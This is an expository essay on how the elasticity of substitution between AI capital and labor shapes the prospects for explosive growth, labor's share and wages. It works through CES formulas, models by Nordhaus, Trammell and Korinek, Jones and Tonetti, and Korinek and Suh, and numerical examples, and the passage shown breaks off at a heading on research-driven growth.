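# The elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labor and the condition for explosive growth

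## What the elasticity of substitution measures and how it bears on growth

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, written σ (sigma), measures how readily producers can use machines, buildings and software in place of workers, or the reverse. Economists have long used it to explain how national income divides between workers and owners of capital. It also affects growth, because an economy can use its output to build more capital but cannot produce more workers in the same way. If capital can replace workers easily enough, an economy may be able to grow by accumulating capital alone, but if extra capital is of little use without extra workers, accumulating it soon adds little to output. AI has revived interest in the question because AI capital (the computers, software, models and robots that run AI) may take over work that earlier machines could not do.

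### Inputs, pay and substitution

A production function gives the output that a business or a whole economy can produce from given amounts of capital, K, and labor, L. For a supermarket that can serve customers with cashiers or self-checkout machines, it gives the number of customers the store can serve per hour with each combination of the two. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else unchanged. The marginal product of a checkout machine is therefore the number of extra customers the store can serve per hour if it installs another machine and keeps the same staff. Marginal products usually diminish as more of an input is added. The first machine shortens the queues a good deal, but the tenth may stand idle unless the store has more people to help customers and watch the exits.

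Growth theory commonly assumes constant returns to scale, so that doubling both capital and labor doubles output. It also assumes that competition pushes the pay of each input to its marginal product, since a business that paid workers less than they added would lose them to a rival. Under these two assumptions, wages and payments to capital add up to total output. The labor share is the fraction that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest.

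Suppose the rental price of a checkout machine falls by 1% relative to a cashier's wage, and the store reorganizes to serve the same customers as cheaply as it can. σ is the percentage by which its ratio of machines to cashiers rises. If every machine needs its own attendant, the ratio stays fixed and σ is zero, as with bicycle frames and wheels. If a machine can do everything a cashier does, the store will use whichever is cheaper for the same work, and σ is infinite, which economists call perfect substitution.

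When machines become cheaper relative to labor, the store spends less on them relative to wages if σ is below one, and more if σ is above one. If the relative price of machines falls by 10% and σ = 0.5, the store raises its ratio of machines to cashiers by only about 5%, so its relative spending on machines falls. At σ = 2, the ratio rises by about 23%, so relative spending on machines rises. Capital and labor are called gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one.

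For a whole economy it is more useful to run the definition backwards. The economy has whatever capital its past saving produced, and prices adjust until somebody uses all of it. When capital grows by 1% relative to labor, the return on capital must fall by 1/σ percent relative to the wage. A high σ therefore means that capital can pile up for a long time before its return suffers much. (σ is distinct from the task elasticity, which measures how easily the output of one task, such as driving, can replace that of another, such as loading.)

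### How σ divides income

The standard formula for this kind of analysis is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, production function, which Kenneth Arrow and colleagues introduced in 1961:

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, and a is a weight between zero and one. A is capital-augmenting technology. Doubling A lets each machine do the work of two. B does the same for workers, so AK and BL are the effective amounts of capital and labor. The substitution parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ. It is negative when σ is below one and positive when σ is above one. Under perfect substitution, ρ equals one and the formula becomes a weighted sum of AK and BL. As σ approaches one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = (AK)^a × (BL)^(1−a).

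The division of income follows in a few lines. Differentiating with respect to K gives the marginal product of capital, a·A^ρ·(Y/K)^(1−ρ). Multiplying by K gives capital's total income, a(AK)^ρ·Y^(1−ρ). The same steps for labor give (1 − a)(BL)^ρ·Y^(1−ρ). Divide the first by the second and the output terms cancel:

capital income / labor income = a/(1 − a) × (AK/BL)^ρ

Suppose capital starts with 35% of income and effective capital then grows tenfold relative to effective labor. At σ = 0.5, capital's share drops to about 5%, because its relative price falls by a larger factor than its relative quantity rises. The share stays at 35% at σ = 1, rises to about 46% at σ = 1.25, and rises to 63% at σ = 2. Whenever σ is above one, the share approaches 100% as AK/BL keeps rising, but the rise needed to get close can be extremely large if σ is only a little above one. Reaching 90% takes a 280-fold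 rise in AK/BL at σ = 2 and about a 1.3 million-fold rise at σ = 1.25.

The effect of additional capital on output also depends on σ. If the 35% economy starts with equal amounts of effective capital and labor and σ is 0.5, adding capital can never raise output by more than 54%, because labor becomes the bottleneck. At σ = 1 output has no ceiling, but each addition to capital raises it by less, and eventually by almost nothing. When σ is above 1, labor still raises output but is not required, since the formula gives positive output even when L is zero.

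### When capital can accumulate forever

That independence puts a floor under the return on capital. As K grows relative to L, the labor term inside the brackets becomes negligible and output per unit of capital falls toward A·a^(1/ρ). Put this value into the expression for capital's marginal product, and the marginal product falls toward the same number. Since 1/ρ equals σ/(σ − 1), the floor is

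A·a^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is one or below, the marginal product of capital has no positive floor and falls to zero as capital accumulates. *The Elasticity of Substitution as an Engine of Growth* (Palivos and Karagiannis, 2010) shows that, for production functions in general, an elasticity that ends up above one is sufficient but not necessary for a floor, and that this floor can produce unbounded growth.

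Whether it does so depends on saving and wear. An economy that saves a fraction s of its output adds sY to its capital each year and loses a fraction δ of the stock to depreciation. If the population grows at rate n, the capital also has to stretch over more workers. With no technical progress, capital per worker rises forever only if

s·A·a^(σ/(σ−1)) > δ + n

Growth does not accelerate even in an economy that meets this condition. Output per unit of capital falls toward its lower limit, so growth slows until it settles at a constant rate.

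The condition is also hard to meet, as an example illustrates. Suppose a is 0.35. At the start, annual output is a third of the capital stock, and the inputs are measured so that AK and BL are equal, which makes A one third. The economy saves 25% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and has a constant population. At first, investment adds 8.3% to the capital stock each year, so capital grows by 3.3% after depreciation. For growth to last, the third column below would have to exceed 5%.

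| σ | Floor on capital's marginal product | Saving rate × floor | Where capital stops growing if A is fixed | Years until the condition holds if A grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.2% | 0.04% | 2.2 times its starting level | about 47 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 1.0% | 2.3 times | about 16 |
| Perfect substitution | 11.7% | 2.9% | 2.6 times | about 5 |

The economy fails the test in every row. At σ = 2 it would fail even if it saved its entire income, and under perfect substitution it would need to save more than 43%. Other starting values would give other results, but the general point seems hard to escape: machines that can replace workers will not sustain growth if they produce too little to pay for their own replacement. The last column shows what changes the outcome, which is progress in the machines themselves. (It treats the 10% as a continuously compounding rate.)

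### From steady growth to accelerating growth

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what happens when that progress never stops. In his model, A rises at a constant rate h, the saving rate is fixed, and workers' own productivity does not improve. He counts only information capital, meaning computing equipment and software, as capital and includes every other input in labor. σ in his model therefore measures how well computing can replace all other inputs.

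The first step is ordinary growth accounting. Output growth is a weighted average of the growth of effective capital and the growth of labor, and the weight on capital is its share of income, α:

growth of Y = α × (h + growth of K) + (1 − α) × n

Capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ. The path of growth then depends on how the capital share α changes, which depends on σ. If σ = 1, α is constant and growth settles at n + αh/(1 − α). With a 35% capital share and capital improving by 10% a year, output grows 5.4 percentage points a year faster than population. If σ is below one, α shrinks toward zero, and so does growth in output per person, however fast computers improve.

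With σ above one, effective capital outgrows labor and α climbs toward one. Output then comes close to c·A·K, where c is a^(σ/(σ−1)), the same term as in the floor. Output per unit of capital is now c·A, which rises at rate h where it previously fell toward a fixed level. The growth rate becomes

growth of Y ≈ h + s·c·A − δ

Because A grows exponentially, so does the middle term. At h = 10% it doubles about every seven years, and nothing in the model stops it, so growth is explosive in the strict sense that its rate rises without bound. The cause is a feedback in which machines produce the output that becomes new machines, and each generation is more productive than the last. The capital stock therefore takes less and less time to double. Nordhaus contrasts this with easy substitution among consumer goods, which can raise overall growth only as far as the growth rate of the fastest-improving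 sector.

To check that the result was neither a mistake nor something for the distant future, Nordhaus ran a simulation with constant labor, σ = 1.25 and A growing at 10% a year. Growth passes 20% a year, his marker for a singularity in his empirical tests, around when capital's share passes 80%. It exceeds 200% a year, the top of his chart's scale, after about 70 years. The long wait is expected because c is only about 0.005 at σ = 1.25 and a = 0.35. Slower progress in capital makes the wait much longer. The simulation is best read as a demonstration of the mechanism, because it assumes 80 years of 10% improvement, enough to make each unit of capital at least two thousand times as productive.

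This path is less extreme than a finite-time singularity. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish "Type I" explosions, in which the growth rate rises without bound but is finite on every date, from "Type II" explosions, in which output becomes infinite by a particular date. Nordhaus's model is Type I because A grows at a fixed rate, so A and the growth rate of output are finite in every year.

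A Type II explosion needs technology to speed up its own improvement, which could happen if AI took over research. In the simplest version that Aghion and colleagues give, A increases at the rate A^(1+φ) per unit of time, with φ above zero. The solution is

A(t) = [A₀^(−φ) − φt]^(−1/φ)

where A₀ is the starting level. The term in brackets reaches zero at t = 1/(φ·A₀^φ), and A passes every finite number before then. With φ = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the whole infinite series fits into twenty. They show that the same thing happens when capital replaces all human researchers and has to accumulate along the way. A σ above one in the production of ordinary goods plays no part in that result, so evidence for one kind of explosion is not automatically evidence for the other. Physics rules out infinite output in any case, as Trammell and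 Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, observe, and the equations can at most describe an economy's path until some other input becomes scarce.

### Labor's share and the wage

In this model, wages can keep rising even as labor's share of income approaches zero. The wage is labor's marginal product, (1 − a)·B^ρ·(Y/L)^(1/σ). If B and L stay fixed, wages grow at 1/σ times the growth rate of output, which is 80% of output growth at σ = 1.25 and half of it at σ = 2. If output grows tenfold at σ = 2, wages roughly triple while labor's share falls from 65% to about 21%. In Nordhaus's simulation, wage growth reaches 200% a year by year 80, even as labor's share approaches zero. Wages rise because more capital makes workers more productive, even when capital and labor are gross substitutes. This effect disappears only under perfect substitution, where wages stagnate unless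 B rises.

The result holds for an economy with two inputs, in which progress simply makes capital more effective. Under those assumptions, two earlier predictions need correcting. Keynes foresaw the "euthanasia of the rentier", with capital so abundant that its owners could no longer live off its scarcity. Nordhaus points out that this describes an economy with σ below one. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, yet he expected nearly all the gains to go to workers. He assumed a near-constant capital share, which is a poor assumption if machines can do everything. With σ above one, Nordhaus writes of the "euthanasia of the laboring classes", by which he means well-paid workers who receive a vanishing part of national income. Living standards in such an economy would depend less on the wage than on who owns the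 capital and how governments tax it.

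## The case that AI will make growth explosive and shrink the labor share

Nordhaus's simulation started with σ above one. Most economists put σ at or below one today, so the case for explosive growth depends on AI raising it. Trammell and Korinek accept that estimate in the September 2025 revision of their review. While capital and labor remain gross complements (σ below one), lasting growth has to come from making workers more productive. Rich countries have raised worker productivity by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. Labor is the scarce input, so inventors gain most by finding ways to use less of it.

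Machines that could do all work would change this, because the work includes building more machines. Under perfect substitution, output is AK + BL, where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.5 and machines never wear out, a stock of machines devoted entirely to building grows by half each year with no extra workers. Inventors then have more reason to improve capital than labor. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives the example of an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, where making the robots 1% more efficient is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. The case for explosive growth depends on this shift in research, because a fixed A gives steady growth at best.

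Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) made an earlier version of the case, defining explosive growth as a rise in gross world product of more than 30% a year. He argued partly from history that for most of the last 10,000 years, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up. That loop broke around 1880, when richer families began having fewer children, but AI systems could take the place of the missing people. He judged explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

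### How rising wages could trigger automation

AI may raise σ through a technical breakthrough, but Trammell and Korinek show that the change could also come from rising wages alone. In their model, businesses can use capital either as equipment, which people work with, or as robots, which do what people do:

Y = T × (zK)^α × [L + θ(1 − z)K]^(1−α)

Here z is the fraction of capital used as equipment, and T is general productivity. Robot productivity, θ, is the number of workers that one unit of capital can replace, so a robot that can replace one worker takes 1/θ units of capital.

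Suppose that all capital is equipment at first. One more unit of equipment adds αY/K to output. The same unit, built as robots, adds θ workers' worth of labor, or θ(1 − α)Y/L. Robots become worth building once the second amount exceeds the first, which happens when

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

Suppose equipment earns a third of income, and the economy has $300,000 of capital and $100,000 of annual output per worker. The wage is then about $67,000, and a robot that can do everything a worker does is worth building if it costs less than $600,000. If the robot costs $15 million, capital per worker would have to grow 25-fold before it was worth building. That takes about 160 years if capital per worker grows by 2% a year. If robots also become 10% cheaper each year, they become worth building after about 27 years.

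Past the threshold, owners divide their capital so that robots and equipment earn the same return. Capital and labor are then perfect substitutes at the margin, even without a new invention. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth and a collapsing labor share will probably come eventually, whether or not current data show signs of them. They also doubt that governments could prevent this outcome forever by steering research toward technologies that help workers, because higher wages make replacing workers more profitable.

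The argument assumes that someone could build such machines at some finite price, and that wages would otherwise keep rising for as long as it takes. Neither assumption seems unreasonable. But the model doesn't predict a date, and the gap between 27 and 160 years in the example comes entirely from the assumed fall in robot prices.

### Fast growth with a stable labor share

Faster growth and a falling labor share usually go together in these models because one production function covers everything the economy makes. Trammell and Korinek separate the two by giving capital goods and consumer goods their own production functions. Machines build machines without human help, so the capital stock grows at the rate sA − δ. Consumer goods still need workers, and their production is Cobb-Douglas:

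C = [(1 − s)K]^α × L^(1−α)

Consumption then grows at α times the growth rate of capital. If α is a third and capital grows by 60% a year, consumption grows by 20% a year, and both rates increase if A rises. Workers still receive a fraction 1 − α of spending on consumer goods, however many machines there are.

The result holds only if σ is exactly one in consumer goods. Above one, labor's share falls as before, and below one, consumption growth is limited by how fast workers become more productive. Trammell and Korinek therefore set the result aside as an edge case. It still matters for interpreting evidence, because factories that run and build more factories without people would not by themselves show that labor's share was about to collapse.

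### Land and other fixed resources

The supply of land is fixed even if robots can build more robots. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed input to the model, representing all natural resources, and give it a constant share of income. In the long run, output and capital grow at the same rate, g. If machines do nearly all the work and land earns 5% of income, g equals the rate of technical progress plus 95% of g, so g is 20 times the rate of technical progress. With today's capital share of about one third, g is 1.5 times that rate. If technical progress is 1% a year, growth would therefore settle at 20% a year instead of 1.5%.

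This growth is very fast but not explosive in the strict sense, because the rate stops rising. It could also take a long time to arrive. In the previous section's example economy, if machines do all the work from the first day, growth starts at about 4% and takes around 80 years to reach 10%. An economy whose machines were more productive at the outset would get there sooner.

The 5% figure is close to current estimates. Trammell and Korinek put the natural resource share below 5%, with no clear upward trend, and note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. The assumption that this share stays constant is more doubtful over long periods. If resources and machines are gross complements, the resource share eventually climbs toward 100% and resources hold back growth, though Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely in the foreseeable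 future.

### What happens to wages

Labor's share falls toward zero in every case below, but the wage itself can go either way. The table assumes that only machines improve.

| Economy after automation | Wage |
|---|---|
| Capital and labor only, σ above one but finite | Rises, at 1/σ times the growth rate of output |
| Capital and labor only, perfect substitution | Stagnates |
| Robot-only production draws capital away from workers | Falls |
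| Land earns 5% of income, σ above one but finite | Rises if σ is below 20, falls if it is above 20 |
| Land earns 5% of income, perfect substitution | Falls toward zero |

In practice, too, wages can rise while the labor share falls. Kausik (2026) estimates that the falling labor share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

Under perfect substitution, wages can stagnate rather than fall, even if a robot can do a person's job for the price of some electricity. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) argues that such robots would undercut workers in a single industry but not across a whole economy, because robots with human skills are like new arrivals in the population. If doubling all the people and all the equipment doubles output, the newcomers leave the wage unchanged once there is enough equipment to go around. This result fails when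 production also needs land, because each additional robot leaves less land for everyone else.

He finds that economists tend to make a different mistake by assuming that wages must rise whenever capital and labor are imperfect substitutes. His counterexample, in the third row of the table, has one sector that uses only robots and another where people work with equipment. When robots improve, owners move capital out of the human sector until it earns the same return in both, which leaves workers with less equipment. If equipment earns a third of income in the human sector, a fourfold improvement in robots halves the wage. To keep wages from falling, workers' productivity has to grow at least half as fast as that of the robots. Which kind of capital improves fastest may therefore matter more for wages than the exact value of σ.

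### Can the return on capital stay high enough?

Trammell and Patel's essay applies this theory to inequality. Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, think he was wrong about the past, because tools such as hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, so accumulation lowered the return on capital and raised wages. But they think he is probably right about the future, because robots will stay useful as they multiply. Capital's share of income would then approach 100%, and almost everything would belong to those who were richest at the transition and saved the most afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), grants that this follows from the premises but disputes several unstated assumptions, including that humans rather than AIs will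 own the capital, though labor's share would vanish in either case.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, questions whether easy substitution means that labor's share will vanish. He finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, perhaps to 70% or 80%. But unless capital and labor are perfect substitutes, capital's share approaches 100% only if capital keeps growing relative to labor forever. The return on capital must then exceed depreciation plus the return that savers require, at every level of capital. This is the accumulation condition again, with savers' impatience in place of a fixed saving rate.

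Albrecht adds that AI makes the condition harder to meet. The progress that lets machines replace workers also makes older machines obsolete, and investors need compensation for that loss. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, lose 30% of their value a year, compared with 5–10% for capital in general by the old rule of thumb. If investors also want 3% a year for waiting, capital would have to return 33% a year indefinitely to meet the condition.

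Albrecht compares the 33% with a limiting return that never changes, but the floor under the return rises with A, so the objection seems right only if A is fixed. In the previous section's example, the floor is about 4% at σ = 2. If A grows by 10% a year, the floor passes 33% after about 21 years. If depreciation were only 5%, the hurdle would be 8%, and the floor would pass it after about 7 years. At σ = 1.25, the floor takes about 52 years to pass 33% and about 38 years to pass 8%. At both values of σ, faster depreciation delays takeoff by about 14 years but does not prevent it.

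Another reason obsolescence cannot keep up with a rising A is that, if machines improve at a steady rate, it adds only a constant amount to the return investors need, while the output from a dollar spent on new machines keeps compounding. If improvement stops, obsolescence stops too. Even AI hardware does not necessarily lose value when better chips arrive. In a June 2026 conversation, Patel said that renting an Nvidia H100 GPU cost more than it had three years earlier, although much better chips were available, because smarter models had made computing more valuable. This is only one price, but it is evidence against the assumption of a 30% annual loss.

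The reply to Albrecht therefore depends on A continuing to rise, and some evidence suggests it has been rising. In preliminary work on key US sectors, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that capital productivity has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than labor productivity and general productivity combined. If A grew at 5% a year, however, all the waits above would double.

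Returns might also be high from the start. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses US data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything and machines replaced all workers. After allowing for wear and the cost of the machines that replace labor, the maximum growth rate is 53–56% a year, doubling the economy roughly every 15 months. That would be well above Albrecht's hurdle. But the calculation assumes complete replacement of labor and is not evidence that AI will achieve it.

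Trammell and Korinek argue that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. Suppose the annual return on investment starts at 10% and rises by a tenth each year. A dollar invested today becomes about $6 after ten years, $600 after twenty and $190 million after thirty. Under standard assumptions about preferences, people offered such returns plan for their consumption to grow faster and faster, which requires them to save enough to keep capital growing. The argument fails if people's desire for more consumption fades quickly enough as they get richer.

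Albrecht's argument about land is stronger. If production requires a fixed input, the return on capital can fall toward zero at a given level of technology, and growth cannot accelerate forever. But capital still grows faster than labor as technology improves, so labor's share still goes to zero. His point about timing also holds, since labor might earn a large part of income for decades. He argues that during those decades, the global tax on capital that Trammell and Patel recommend would hurt workers, because savers who insist on a given after-tax return would build less capital and wages would fall.

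### Goods that people value because a person made them

People may tire of machine-made goods and spend their money on things that only another person can provide, such as a concert by human musicians. Trammell takes up this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. He gives consumers this measure of satisfaction:

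u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. These consumers care far more about machine-made goods, which can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, compared with 1 from human services. But as machine-made goods become plentiful while human services stay scarce, each additional machine-made good is eventually worth so little that total spending on them shrinks. If L stays at 1, human services account for about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Labor's share in this economy therefore rises toward 100%, even if machines reproduce explosively.

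The economist Alex Imas, who took part in the June conversation with Patel, thinks such demand could extend well beyond performers. Patients might pay for a human doctor to deliver a diagnosis even if machines did everything else. In an experiment he described, participants spending real money valued a unique art print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When they learned there would be 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot, while the price of the AI print did not change. The result suggests that people pay for a connection with the maker. It does not show whether they would spend a growing share of their income on such connections as they became richer, and Imas says economists lack the data to tell.

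Trammell expects these preferences to slow the fall in labor's share but not reverse it. Other things will also stay scarce, including minerals, natural beaches and historical artifacts. US mining is already 1.2% of GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%. Human services also take up the customer's time, and people may not want them even for free if machines offer a much better way to spend it. And even a few people who never tire of accumulating capital would dominate spending in the long run, because they save the most.

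His main argument is that AI that can design new goods might keep machine-made output valuable. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Similarly, although only Coca-Cola could sell its original drink, that drink fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today because rivals kept introducing alternatives.

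The history is suggestive, but machines have never before been able to copy everything about a service except the fact that a person provides it. It is hard to infer from soda sales how much people will pay just to have a person provide a service. Trammell told Patel that his central prediction was a negligible share for such services, "though it could go either way".

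## The case that tasks only people can do will limit growth

A preference for human performers is one reason people might keep a large share of income. A more common argument is that machines will be unable to do some necessary work, and that this work will limit growth in the rest of the economy.

The argument starts from Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the fast industries tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Suppose people want equal amounts of manufactured goods and nursing care, and half of all workers produce each. If factory workers become ten times as productive, one worker in eleven can make the goods while the other ten provide care. Output of both rises by only 82%. Even infinitely productive factories could only double output, because every worker would then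 be providing care. After that, growth would depend on improving work that is, in the words of Aghion and colleagues, "essential and yet hard to improve".

### Why automation acts like progress in labor

Aghion and colleagues apply the same logic to automation. In their model, output combines many tasks, and the task elasticity, ε, is below one. This makes the tasks weak links, so a shortage of one limits total output because the others cannot easily replace it. Machines can do a share b of the tasks, and people do the rest. One unit of capital or labor produces one unit of any task it can do. If businesses spread each input evenly across its tasks, every automated task gets K/b of capital and every human task gets L/(1 − b) of labor.

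At ε = 0.5, the CES formula averages reciprocals:

1/Y = b × 1/(K/b) + (1 − b) × 1/(L/(1 − b)) = b²/K + (1 − b)²/L

The many tasks have collapsed into an ordinary production function with two inputs. Effective capital is K/b², effective labor is L/(1 − b)², and σ equals the task elasticity as long as b stays fixed. (For other task elasticities, the power of 2 in the effective amounts becomes 1/(1 − ε).)

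In this formula, automating more tasks makes capital less effective, because it spreads the same machines more thinly, and makes labor more effective, because it concentrates the same workers on fewer tasks. When b rises from 50% to 75%, effective labor quadruples and effective capital falls by more than half. Output still rises if machines are plentiful, because labor was the bottleneck. Automation therefore works like progress that makes workers more productive, which is the kind that gives steady growth when capital and labor are gross complements.

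Suppose machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, so that the share left to people, 1 − b, falls by 1% a year. Effective labor then grows by about 2% a year. If no tasks are automated at the start, machines do 63% of tasks after a century and 95% after three. As b approaches one, effective capital approaches K, and both capital and output settle at 2% growth.

Capital's share of income is b²Y/K, which approaches Y/K. If the economy saves 21% of its output and loses 5% of its capital each year, the capital stock settles at three years' output, so capital's share settles at one third. The other two thirds goes to people doing a fraction of tasks that shrinks toward zero, because those tasks remain essential and their price rises relative to everything else.

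This outcome requires fairly slow automation. In the example, capital can't grow by more than 16% a year, which is the saving rate minus depreciation. If machines took over more than about 8% of the remaining tasks each year, effective labor would outgrow capital, and capital's share would approach 100%.

It also requires that machines never improve at the tasks they already do. Aghion and colleagues ran another simulation in which general productivity rose by 2% a year and automation proceeded just fast enough to keep capital's share of income constant, and growth accelerated for 150 years. A stable capital share is therefore weak evidence that bottlenecks are limiting growth.

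### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use a richer version of this model to account for US growth since 1950. Each task has one productivity level for machines and another for people, and a business automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving at the task faster than the worker would have:

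productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

Productivity growth here means output growth that more capital and labor do not explain. Its baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any general progress.

It is hard to measure how many tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far businesses had automated them in each decade. For US private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

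Jones and Tonetti assume a task elasticity of 0.3. They regard estimates of σ as an upper limit on the task elasticity, because σ also reflects how easily businesses can move tasks from people to machines. At 0.3, automating 1% of the remaining tasks raises effective labor by 1.43%, so automation contributed about 2.4% a year. Effective labor grew by only 2.3% a year in total, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. Improvements in machines must then account for all of the 1.2% annual productivity growth. Since capital received 35% of income on average, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

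The gap is at least 3 points in all the sectors they studied, including farming, retail and car making. This is lower than the 5 points in Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, so the waits calculated from that draft in the previous section would be longer. They also estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, even if machines and people had improved at the same rates. Better machines were of limited use until businesses could apply them to more tasks.

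Jones and Tonetti present these figures as lower bounds, assuming that businesses tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first. It seems plausible that machines improved faster than people, but the size of the gap is very sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates of automation over seventy years of industrial history. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the lower bound on the gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The gap also varies with the task elasticity, from 2.2 points at an elasticity of 0.1 to 6.2 points at 0.5.

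### The projected acceleration

Jones and Tonetti use an extreme case to show how strongly weak links limit output. Suppose machines became infinitely productive at all the cognitive tasks that people now do, which they take to be a third of the economy. Output would rise by less than a fifth at a task elasticity of 0.3, rise by half at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75. But the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out the displaced workers who could move into those tasks and the extra machines that a richer economy could build.

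Their full projection allows for both, and for research that benefits from automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Output per person in 2060 is 13% above its earlier trend, compared with 19% in the January draft.

For about 75 years, growth is almost the same whether or not machines can eventually do every task. After that, growth explodes if they can. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. If the share of tasks that need people approaches zero but never reaches it, growth climbs toward 19% a year over a very long period. Even this pessimistic projection for the coming decades is compatible with extraordinary growth later.

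Suppose instead that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about double the actual rate at the time. Jones and Tonetti consider the two versions extremes and expect something in between.

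### When labor stops being scarce

But AI may be able to do every task. Then b equals one, no human bottleneck remains, and the economy behaves as described in the previous section. Korinek and Suh (2024) show in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that the bottleneck can disappear even before AI can do every task, if automation outpaces the accumulation of capital.

Their argument compares the amount of capital in each automated task, K/b, with the amount of labor in each human task, L/(1 − b). As b rises, the machines spread out and the workers crowd together. Once the two amounts are equal, an additional worker is no more useful in a human task than in an automated one. Some workers then do the same jobs as machines, for the same pay. This happens when

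K/L ≤ b/(1 − b)

Past this threshold, capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin, and output is K + L. The threshold does not depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so the result holds even when tasks are very poor substitutes for one another.

The table applies the formula to an economy with ten units of capital, one unit of labor and a task elasticity of 0.5.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Capital's share of income |
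|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 35% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 89% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 91% |

Automation raises wages until machines can do about 70% of tasks, and then the wage falls by almost four fifths. The drop happens later and faster if tasks are harder to substitute for one another. At a task elasticity of 0.2, Korinek and Suh find that total wages fall by about 85% once automation passes roughly 83%. Rising wages early in automation would therefore be a poor predictor of later wages.

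If automation stops at 91% and the economy keeps accumulating capital, capital per worker (K/L) rises above the threshold and labor becomes scarce again. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI quickly automates a large block of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then recover as capital accumulates. To keep labor from becoming a bottleneck again, the share of tasks left to people has to shrink about as fast as capital per worker grows. If capital per worker grew by 5% a year, automation would have to proceed at about three times the historical rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate. Partial automation therefore supports rapid growth for as long as automation stays unusually fast, while full automation removes the labor bottleneck permanently.

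Whether full automation will come depends on how difficult the remaining tasks are. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. Since the human brain has finite computing power, there may be a most difficult human task, and machines would eventually be able to do it as computing power grew. In their simulations with full automation in 5 or 20 years, output grows up to about ten times as fast as it would if automation continued at its traditional pace, and wages collapse as the last tasks are automated. If there is no most difficult task and enough hard tasks always remain, wages can rise forever.

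Automated tasks could also limit growth. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics leave power plants little room to become more efficient. If an essential task depends on the efficiency of power plants, automating the task does not remove that limit. But an economy can build more power plants, so slow progress in such a task restricts growth less than a fixed supply of workers does, unless the task also needs another input in fixed supply.

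### New tasks for people

The models so far have a fixed list of tasks, but many of today's jobs did not exist a century ago. Aghion and colleagues describe a proposal by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that people may invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones. The automated share of tasks could then stay constant indefinitely, and so could capital's share of income.

Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for AI systems was a new job in the 2020s, but it consists of deciding what one wants, describing it, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People could already do all of these things, and a machine that can do each of them can also do the new job. Jones and Tonetti argue that if every task is essential, adding a task can lower output by creating another weak link. They prefer to think of inventions as new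 ways of doing old tasks, such as plowing a field with a tractor instead of an ox.

The answer based on recombination seems right for machines that can do everything people can, since they could do new tasks as well as old ones. It is less convincing for the period before such machines exist. Machines may be able to do every step of a new job but still be bad at combining them, and people could keep an advantage in new work for years while businesses learned to automate it.

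### Explosive growth through research

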